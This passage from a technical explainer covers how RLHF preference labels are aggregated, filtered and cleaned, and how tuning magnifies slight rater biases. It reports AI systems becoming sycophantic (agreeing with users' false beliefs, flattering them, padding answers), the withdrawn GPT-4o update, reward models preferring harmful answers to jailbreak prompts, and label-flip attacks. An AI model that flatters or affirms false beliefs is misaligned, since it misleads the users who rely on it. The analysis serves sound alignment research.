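The reward model ranks answer B first, although 60% of raters prefer answer A to B. Without answer C in the data, it would rank A first. The model's ranking of answers that raters disagree about can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset. If a developer adds old comparisons with weaker answers, the ranking of two good ones may change.

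Borda counts also don't measure how much a choice matters to people. In an example from the paper, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students' feedback, and most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the 20% of students with low incomes gain 10 units each from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 unit each from the inconvenience. Students gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

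Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training on mixed labels ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Ordinary carelessness may add roughly this kind of noise. In general, though, no method that uses only comparison data can recover the average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues favour giving less weight to labels that fail a consistency test, or leaving them out. To see what difference this could make, they split PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency score. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. They then simulated majority votes by panels of five and report that filtering changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the 150 prompts.

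That figure seems to combine two filters. According to the paper's appendix, verdicts flipped relative to a vote by all raters on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did, for a total of 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters alone would then flip about 11%.

The inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with prompts picked at random from everything that person rated. It is also not based on repeat judgements. A rater who gives an academic question about self-harm 20 points and a request for instructions 95 gets a high inconsistency score, although she may have judged both carefully, while someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 95 looks perfectly consistent. This could explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

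A consistency test compares raters with themselves, so someone with an unusual but steady view passes. This is the reply to critics who worry that filtering removes minorities. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that race, sex, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in raters' inconsistency scores. This is somewhat reassuring about demographic groups but less so about viewpoints, because their filter would remove the more permissive raters and make the overall standard stricter.

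A filter based on exact repeats would be easier to defend. The paper suggests that 5–8% of each rater's work be items she has already judged, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents per label, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is too few to judge individuals. If a rater agrees with herself 75% of the time, 20 repeats measure that rate with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Pooling the repeats of 40 such raters reduces the margin to about 3 points, which is enough to estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement comes from raters answering inconsistently.

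Filtering may not improve the reward model either. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help, and that it was better to include even low-confidence labels. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they describe the effect of doing so as an open question.

### Modelling the spread

A third option is to keep the disagreement and have the reward model represent it. Ordinary reward models don't do this well. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label.

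Their alternative gives each answer a mean reward and a variance. It uses these to predict how many raters will call the pair a tie, prefer one answer slightly or prefer it strongly, and it is trained to match the raters' actual votes. On MultiPref it predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary model, at 66%. It was better at picking out contested pairs, scoring 0.62 against the ordinary model's 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5. It would still miss many contested pairs or flag many uncontroversial ones.

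Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar method on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had the reward models score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs.

A model that predicted a range of possible scores did worse than the ordinary model when the researchers used its average score, preferring harmful answers 32% of the time. When they used a score near the bottom of its range, that rate fell to 13%, because harmful answers scored well on one criterion and badly on the other. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

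A wide spread shows that labels conflict but not why, since careless raters can produce it as easily as raters who really disagree. To separate the two causes, a reward model needs data on which rater made each choice. It can then, for instance, learn a set of numbers that represents each rater's tastes and use them to adjust its scores for that rater. This should improve predictions for raters with steady tastes but not for careless ones.

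*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that people differ in predictable ways. In the study, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, and adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their ratings. Part of the gain may come from learning that some people give higher numbers to everything.

Raters' backgrounds were a poor substitute for their own ratings. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which leaves little for traits to explain. A developer who adjusts scores by demographic group would still miss most of the differences between raters.

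Even if a reward model can predict each rater's preferences separately, the developer still has to decide whose preferences to apply to a new user. For length and format, the chatbot can follow the user's own choices or ask. Refusals are harder because answering a dangerous request affects people other than the user, so the developer has to set a policy and write it into the raters' instructions.

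## How do raters' quirks reach the finished model's behaviour?

A slight preference among raters can become a very common habit in the finished model. The reward model turns the preference into a small difference in score, and tuning then favours the higher-scoring answers on every prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a habit more common. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, but the same mathematics applies to any trait of an answer.

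### How a 55–45 preference grows

As in the derivation of DPO, under the policy that best trades reward against drift, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a weight, w = exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the KL penalty. The weight grows faster with reward when β is smaller, so 1/β measures the strength of optimisation.

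Let g equal 1 for an answer that has the habit and 0 for one that doesn't. Before tuning, the habit's share of answers is E[g], an average over the starting model's answers. After tuning it is E[gw]/E[w], with both averages still over the starting model's answers. The change is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

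A habit spreads whenever answers that show it carry more weight in tuning, on average, than answers that don't, whatever the reason for the extra weight. For example, if the starting model tends to use bulleted lists in its better answers, tuning will produce more lists even if raters have no opinion about them.

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers open with a compliment such as "Great question!", and that raters pick the answer with the compliment 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the compliment adds log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, to the score. With β at 0.1, the optimisation strength is 10, so the compliment multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.4. The odds of a compliment rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so the finished model opens about 45% of its answers with one.

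| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Extra weight for a compliment | Answers with a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 20 | 55 | 86% |

The calculation assumes that tuning reaches its optimum and that compliments are equally common in good and bad answers. Real training only approximates the optimum, and compliments will often be more common in one kind of answer than the other, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the result of a particular training run.

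The result also depends on how common the habit was in the starting model. A compliment that appears in 0.1% of the starting model's answers reaches only 0.7% at strength 10, and one that the starting model never writes can't spread. The same comparisons can therefore give one model an obvious habit and leave another almost unchanged.

Reusing a reward model on successive models compounds the effect. If the developer takes the tuned policy as the next starting model and tunes it at the same strength against the same reward, the rate of compliments rises from 45% to 86%, as if the strength had doubled. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it now measures distance from a model that already has the habit.

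Best-of-N sampling also spreads habits, but less strongly. An answer that outscores a fraction U of the policy's answers gets a weight of N × U^(N−1), which is at most N. If the scores of otherwise similar answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 sampling would raise compliments from 10% to only about 13%.

### Which comparisons create the bias

To find where the difference in reward comes from, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic averages the log-odds of raters' choices over all such pairs:

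$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{raters prefer the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{raters prefer the correcting answer})}\right]$$

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers. When B is positive, light tuning makes the policy more sycophantic.

How often agreement wins isn't enough to tell whether tuning will increase it. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09 because the absurd answers lose so heavily, so very light tuning would slightly reduce agreement.

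Stronger tuning would instead increase agreement. At strength 10, the policy hardly ever writes the absurd answers, and each of the other agreeing answers has almost 58 times the weight of a correction. If agreement started at 50%, it would rise to 98%. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore miss a habit that tuning would make more common.

### The bias in public reward models

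Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer, usually a wrong one, or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average than those written to be accurate.

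The researchers then drew N answers to each prompt from a different model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and less common on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO tuning than before.

The best-of-N result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same reward model both measured the bias and chose the winning answers. It does show that a bias measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. But the researchers didn't examine any human labels in these tests, so they can't say how much of the bias came from raters.

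Agreement may also not explain all of the bias, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and the researchers did not control for differences in length or tone. Some of the agreement was also harmless. For example, one prompt asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first large attempt to find this preference in human labels, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness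 also made an answer more likely to be preferred. With a 6-point effect, raters prefer the answer with the feature 56% of the time, which in the compliment example would raise a habit's frequency from 10% to 55% at strength 10.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated mistakes more often and slanted its feedback further towards what users wanted to hear. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

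They also tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. Polish probably accounts for much of that figure, because the persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

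In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out pairs in which both answers agreed with the user equally.

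| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Agreed less | More agreeable answer won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak. That seems too reassuring for the first two datasets, because a reward model learns nothing about agreement from pairs whose two answers agree with the user equally. In the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, a stronger preference than the 55–45 split in the compliment example. But these figures don't control for other qualities of the answers, and the preference was often largest where the user was right. A reward model might still learn from those cases that agreement is good in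 general.

When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in the Chatbot Arena dataset preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points.

The raters may not be the cause of this, because the prompts, instructions and answers also differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train policies on the labels. For a cleaner test, researchers could have two groups of raters judge the same pairs, train a reward model on each group's labels, and tune the same starting model against each reward model. If the first group preferred answers with a certain habit by 59–41 and the second by 52–48, with all else equal, tuning at strength 10 would raise the habit from 10% of answers to about 80% with the first group and 20% with the second.

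Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the preference is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who shares a misconception will like an answer that repeats it. Community Alignment's raters judged answers to their own prompts but showed the smallest preference of the three groups. That counts slightly against the conjecture, though one model wrote all of the answers and the two answers in most pairs were equally agreeable.

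In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an AI judge, using pairs of scoring guides. One guide in each pair emphasised a value such as supportiveness, and the other emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained with the first guide agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained with the second. The gap grew to 1.7 points after 500 steps and 3.0 after 1,000.

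The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to encourage agreement. With 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. The experiment supports the idea that tuning amplifies a bias in the reward, but it used no human labels.

### Longer answers

Length is the clearest case of a slight bias in the labels causing a large change in behaviour. Singhal and colleagues found that in each of their three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. But the reward models gave much higher scores to long answers, and PPO then made the policies wordier. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers from the tuned and untuned models within length bands of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

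| | General questions, human labels | Technical questions, upvotes | Conversations, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after tuning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On the human-labelled questions, tuned answers scored hardly better than untuned answers of the same length. The technical answers were already close to the length limit, which may be why less of their improvement came from length.

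Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the untuned model about as often as ordinary PPO did, winning 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons against PPO's 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models imitating human judges, and they may also favour long answers.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. On the general questions, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight untuned answers gave 141 tokens, yet those answers won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

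A heavier KL penalty should slow the growth of any habit, but tripling it noticeably shortened only one of the three policies' answers, cutting the average length on general questions from 230 tokens to 120. When the researchers instead balanced the human-labelled data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model stopped favouring length. Its accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little else.

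### "Delve" and other overused words

Chatbots overuse certain words, and a popular theory is that this comes from the raters. One version holds that "delve" is common in the English of African countries where AI companies hire raters. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found no support for that version in an initial search of a corpus of regional Englishes. The paper also identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than people did.

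They then asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without these words. The 607 ratings they kept showed a slight preference for abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, raters chose the alternative about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the other pairs. The researchers had made ChatGPT include words chosen at random, which may have spoiled some abstracts.

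A second experiment avoided this problem. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after instruction and preference training to find words that the later version used more. They had the later version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords and discarded those containing any of the 21 notorious words. They then paired abstracts containing many of the newly identified words with abstracts of similar length containing few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding nearly half the participants, most of them for failing attention checks.

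Raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The paper reports this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from about 200 people judging only 30 pairs. The paper also fits a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its standard error of about 1.6 percentage points puts the true preference between about 49% and 55%. That range includes 50%, so the evidence for a preference is suggestive at best.

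A preference this small could still matter. In the compliment example, a 52.4% preference would make a habit more common, from 10% to 22% of answers, at strength 10. But the paired abstracts differed in many words, so the preference for any single word was probably much smaller.

"Nuanced", the word that increased most, doesn't fit the theory well. It was more than 80 times as common in the later Llama's text as in the earlier one's, but raters chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Perhaps these raters had learned to associate the word with AI, or Meta's raters had different tastes. The later Llama had also gone through other kinds of training, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of preference data.

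### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The path through training is much better documented for one of ChatGPT's verbal habits, mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

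OpenAI measured the covariance from Shapira's theorem in a commercial system when it compared outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher.

The theorem treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts should change only Nerdy answers. In practice, the same parameters produce every answer, and as mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

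Reusing the model's outputs as training data may have spread the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had by then dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. In its coding tool, the company relied on an instruction to the model instead.

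OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured goblins or attribute this to human raters, so the case is evidence of how a habit spreads but not of where it began. It also suggests that deleting suspect comparisons may come too late if developers have already used the model's answers as training examples for its successor.

### The GPT-4o update

Human feedback played a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term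 feedback".

Changing the balance between rewards can be enough to make flattery more common, even if each reward scores flattery the same as before. In an invented example, the main reward takes 0.2 off the score of a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.3. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, a flattering answer loses 0.10 overall, and at strength 10 flattery falls from 10% of answers to 4%. If the two rewards have equal weight, a flattering answer gains 0.05 and flattery rises from 10% to 15%.

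OpenAI's checks failed for different reasons. None of the automated evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it.

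### Checking one reward model with another

Anthropic's split-data test is a more systematic check, but it has a similar blind spot. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned policies against the first model. The second model gave the policies similar scores at first, but its scores later fell behind the first model's.

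Suppose tuning raises the first reward model's score by 2.0. Of this, 1.0 comes from better answers, 0.6 from raters' preference for length, which appears in both halves of the data, and 0.4 from errors found only in the first half. The second reward model's score rises by 1.6. The gap of 0.4 measures the errors specific to the first half, but the 0.6 from length still looks like real improvement.

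Some errors are specific to one half, such as chance labels and individual comparisons that the first reward model memorised, but a consistent preference among raters will usually appear in both. If raters favour a habit 55% of the time and each half contains 10,000 pairs that differ in it, the share of pairs where they favour it will almost certainly be between 54% and 56% in each half. With only 100 such pairs in each half, the share might be 60% in one and 50% in the other, so the test might expose the habit. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes a shared quirk harder to detect this way.

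Splitting the data by rater or by collection batch would expose more problems than a random split does, as with held-out test sets, but no split reveals flawed instructions or a bias inherited from a shared base model. The Anthropic researchers warned that their two reward models might fail in the same way.

A developer who suspects a particular habit can count how often it appears in the model's answers before and after tuning. Asking more raters of the same kind to compare the two versions would not help with a shared quirk, since they would probably like it too. If compliments have gone from 10% of answers to 45%, 200 answers from each version are plenty to show it. Detecting a change in the use of a single word takes far more text. At the rates that Juzek and Ward measured, "nuanced" would appear about once in 2,000 answers of 500 words from the earlier Llama, and about 50 times in as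 many from the later one.

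## Which training methods cope with wrong or biased labels?

Several training methods can undo much of the harm from random labelling errors. Most of them don't correct biases that raters share, and some make those biases worse, because a loss function treats a consistent bias the same way as a real preference.

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose 80% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but each label has a 20% chance of coming out reversed. A then wins 64% of the labels through correct records (0.8 × 0.8) and another 4% through reversed ones (0.2 × 0.2), or 68% in total. In general, if the true preference is p and the flip rate is e, the recorded share is

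$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flips pull every preference towards 50%, but the majority's answer stays ahead as long as the flip rate e is below 50%. A ranking of many answers by average win rate also stays the same, because flips shrink each win rate's distance from 50% by the same factor.

The margins do suffer. With 20% flips and plenty of labels, a reward model would learn these:

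| True preference | Share of recorded labels | True margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The learned margin shrinks most for the strongest preferences. If 99% of raters would reject a dangerous answer, the reward model learns a smaller margin for that preference than it should learn for one shared by 80% of raters. These smaller margins matter in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N sampling.

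Flips also make the data less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) estimates that at a flip rate of e, a developer needs about 1/(1−2e)² times as many comparisons to reach the same quality. A rate of 20% requires 2.8 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can choose a loss that, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on clean labels. Let m be the margin of A over B. The ordinary loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) when the label favours A and ℓ(−m) when it favours B. The corrected losses for the two labels, C_A and C_B, have to satisfy

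$$(1-e)\,C_A + e\,C_B = \ell(m), \qquad e\,C_A + (1-e)\,C_B = \ell(-m)$$

The left-hand equation covers pairs whose true label is A, and the right-hand one covers pairs whose true label is B. Solving them gives

$$C_A = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

The robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues also works for reward models. When 20% of labels are flipped, it equals 1.33 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label.

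Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the second term where robust DPO subtracts it: (1−e)ℓ(m) + eℓ(−m). This is label smoothing, which trains the model to give the recorded label an 80% chance instead of certainty. With many labels on the 80–20 pair, the three losses lead to different results:

| Loss | Preference learned | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 0.75 |
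| Conservative DPO | 61% | 0.44 |
| Robust DPO | 80% | 1.39 |

The flips have already shrunk the preference once, and smoothing shrinks it again.

Smoothing looks better when each pair has only one label and the model trains on it repeatedly. Conservative DPO stops widening the margin once the model gives the recorded label an 80% chance. Robust DPO adds a constant, 0.33 at this flip rate, to the usual push on the margin, so it keeps widening the margin however confident the model becomes. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this makes updates on flipped labels more aggressive in the wrong direction, and rely on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh them. That works while the model is learning patterns common to many pairs, but a model that memorises individual pairs can keep lowering the robust loss indefinitely, on flipped labels as well as correct ones. Robust DPO therefore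 seems better suited to one pass over a large dataset, and smoothing (including the iterative kind) to repeated passes.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by tuning GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. The highest possible score was 1.

| Training method | Ordinary loss | Conservative | Robust | Ordinary loss, clean labels |
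|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Smoothing helped PPO but hurt DPO. The test suited the robust loss because the labels were flipped in exactly the way that loss is designed to handle, and because DPO training lasted only about 1.6 passes over the data.

Outside such a test, nobody knows the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four assumed rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and got the best results with 10%. A developer can't infer the rate directly from how often raters disagree, because under the Bradley–Terry model people split on close pairs even when no labels are flipped. Guessing too high makes the model overconfident. If the labels contain no flips and the developer assumes 20%, the correction turns a true 75% preference into 92%.

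### When the errors point the same way

Suppose a fifth of raters always pick the longer answer and the rest judge on merit. If two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the labels: 20% from the raters who look only at length, and half of the other 80%. A developer who mistakes this for a 20% flip rate and applies the robust loss gets

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1 - 0.4} = 0.67$$

The correction turns a 60–40 split into 67–33, when it should be 50–50. Tuning then magnifies the difference. Under the formula for how habits spread, a habit that starts in 10% of answers would reach 46% at optimisation strength 5 with the original labels and 78% with the corrected ones.

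The problem gets worse when the longer answer is also the better one. If 80% of the careful raters prefer it, it gets 84% of all labels. Random flips at a 20% rate can't produce a share above 80%, so the robust loss has no finite best margin and keeps pushing the scores apart. Conservative DPO would reduce the 60–40 split to 56–44, but it would also weaken sound preferences.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that the robust correction is unbiased only if label flips are independent of one another and equally likely in both directions. Someone who deliberately tampers with labels has no reason to meet these conditions, and errors caused by a rater's habits need not meet them either.

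### How many flips can a reward model tolerate?

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. As the flip formula predicts, their probabilities moved towards 50% as the researchers flipped more labels. The models had been overconfident on UltraFeedback, so this shift brought their predictions closer to the actual frequencies and halved the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09.

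Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely noise invariant, which overstates their result. On Anthropic's data, Llama 2 7B kept only 79% of its best accuracy. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so a model whose best accuracy was 70% would be close to guessing after such a drop. On the Chatbot Arena votes, all four models kept at least 92% of their accuracy. The labels were flipped regardless of the answers' content, so the experiment is reassuring about misclicks but not about raters' quirks.

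### Losses that trust some labels less

A different approach assumes no flip rate and prepares for the worst within limits. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the share q of votes for an answer. If the model currently favours that answer, their method, DPO-PRO, trains it towards a lower share:

$$\hat{p} = q - \sqrt{\rho\, q\,(1-q)}$$

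The constant ρ sets how cautious DPO-PRO is. At ρ = 0.1, a 95–5 vote becomes 88–12, a 70–30 vote becomes 56–44, and the model learns a 60–40 vote as a tie. A single label counts as a 100–0 vote, for which the square root is zero, so DPO-PRO works exactly like DPO. To differ from DPO, it needs several votes per pair, probabilities from an AI judge, or labels that the developer has already smoothed.

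Kim and colleagues tuned a small model, Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to supply the true preferences and mixed in reversed preferences at rates of 30% and 60%. They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with Dr. DPO, an earlier robust loss. An AI judge compared the tuned models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
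| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO did slightly worse under light noise and slightly better under heavy noise. But at a flip rate of 60%, most labels are wrong and an 80% preference appears as 44%, so the best fix is to reverse the labels. A cautious method has an advantage there because it learns less from the data, which is little evidence that it helps at realistic error rates.

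The same group had more success on a practical task in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025). A tuned model wrote scoring rules that decide which mothers in a health programme receive one of 210 weekly phone calls. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO's rules scored between 5,791 and 5,905 points on a human-designed measure, compared with 5,707 for DPO, but the AI judge's verdicts were mixed. Every method also did better on the human-designed measure with added flips than without. The researchers suggest that the labels were already very noisy and that more noise made the models less likely to fit accidental patterns.

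Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. In its simplest setting, the weight is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the recorded label, so a label given 90% counts nine times as much as one given 10%. If the model is mostly right, this reduces the effect of wrong labels. But a high loss can also come from a correct label on a difficult pair, or from a rater with unusual tastes.

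The most recent side-by-side test comes from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*. Their own method gives each position in the two answers a separate weight, which is lower where the policy finds the rejected answer's word unusually likely compared with the preferred answer's. These are win rates, as judged by a GPT model, after training on AlpacaFarm with 30% of labels flipped:

| Method | Treatment of labels | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-4B |
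|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Takes them as given | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Conservative DPO | Smooths them all | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Robust DPO | Corrects for a flip rate | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Dr. DPO | Gives less weight to high-loss pairs | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| fDPO | Filters pairs | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| SamS | Filters pairs | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | Weights each position | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Every robust method beat ordinary DPO, but their ranking differed between the two models. Flipped labels were harder to handle when they fell mostly on close pairs, as human errors probably do. On Anthropic's harmlessness data with heavy noise, PORT led DPO by 12.5 points when the flips were uniform and by 9.0 when they depended on how close the pair was. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO fell from 8.4 points to 5.0.

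The paper's analysis also implies that, in repeated training, reweighting matters most in the later stages, when flipped labels make up a growing part of what the model has left to learn. Early on, the model gives every label about a 50% chance, so reducing the weight of suspicious pairs removes more sound information than noise. When 20% of labels are flipped uniformly, the method can be relied on to help only after the model gives correct labels an average probability above 80%.

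Other recent methods go further than reweighting. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair is correct, reversed or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this family of methods has guarantees about the final policy or the training procedure, but none that establish which labels are wrong.

### Relabelling by a vote of reward models

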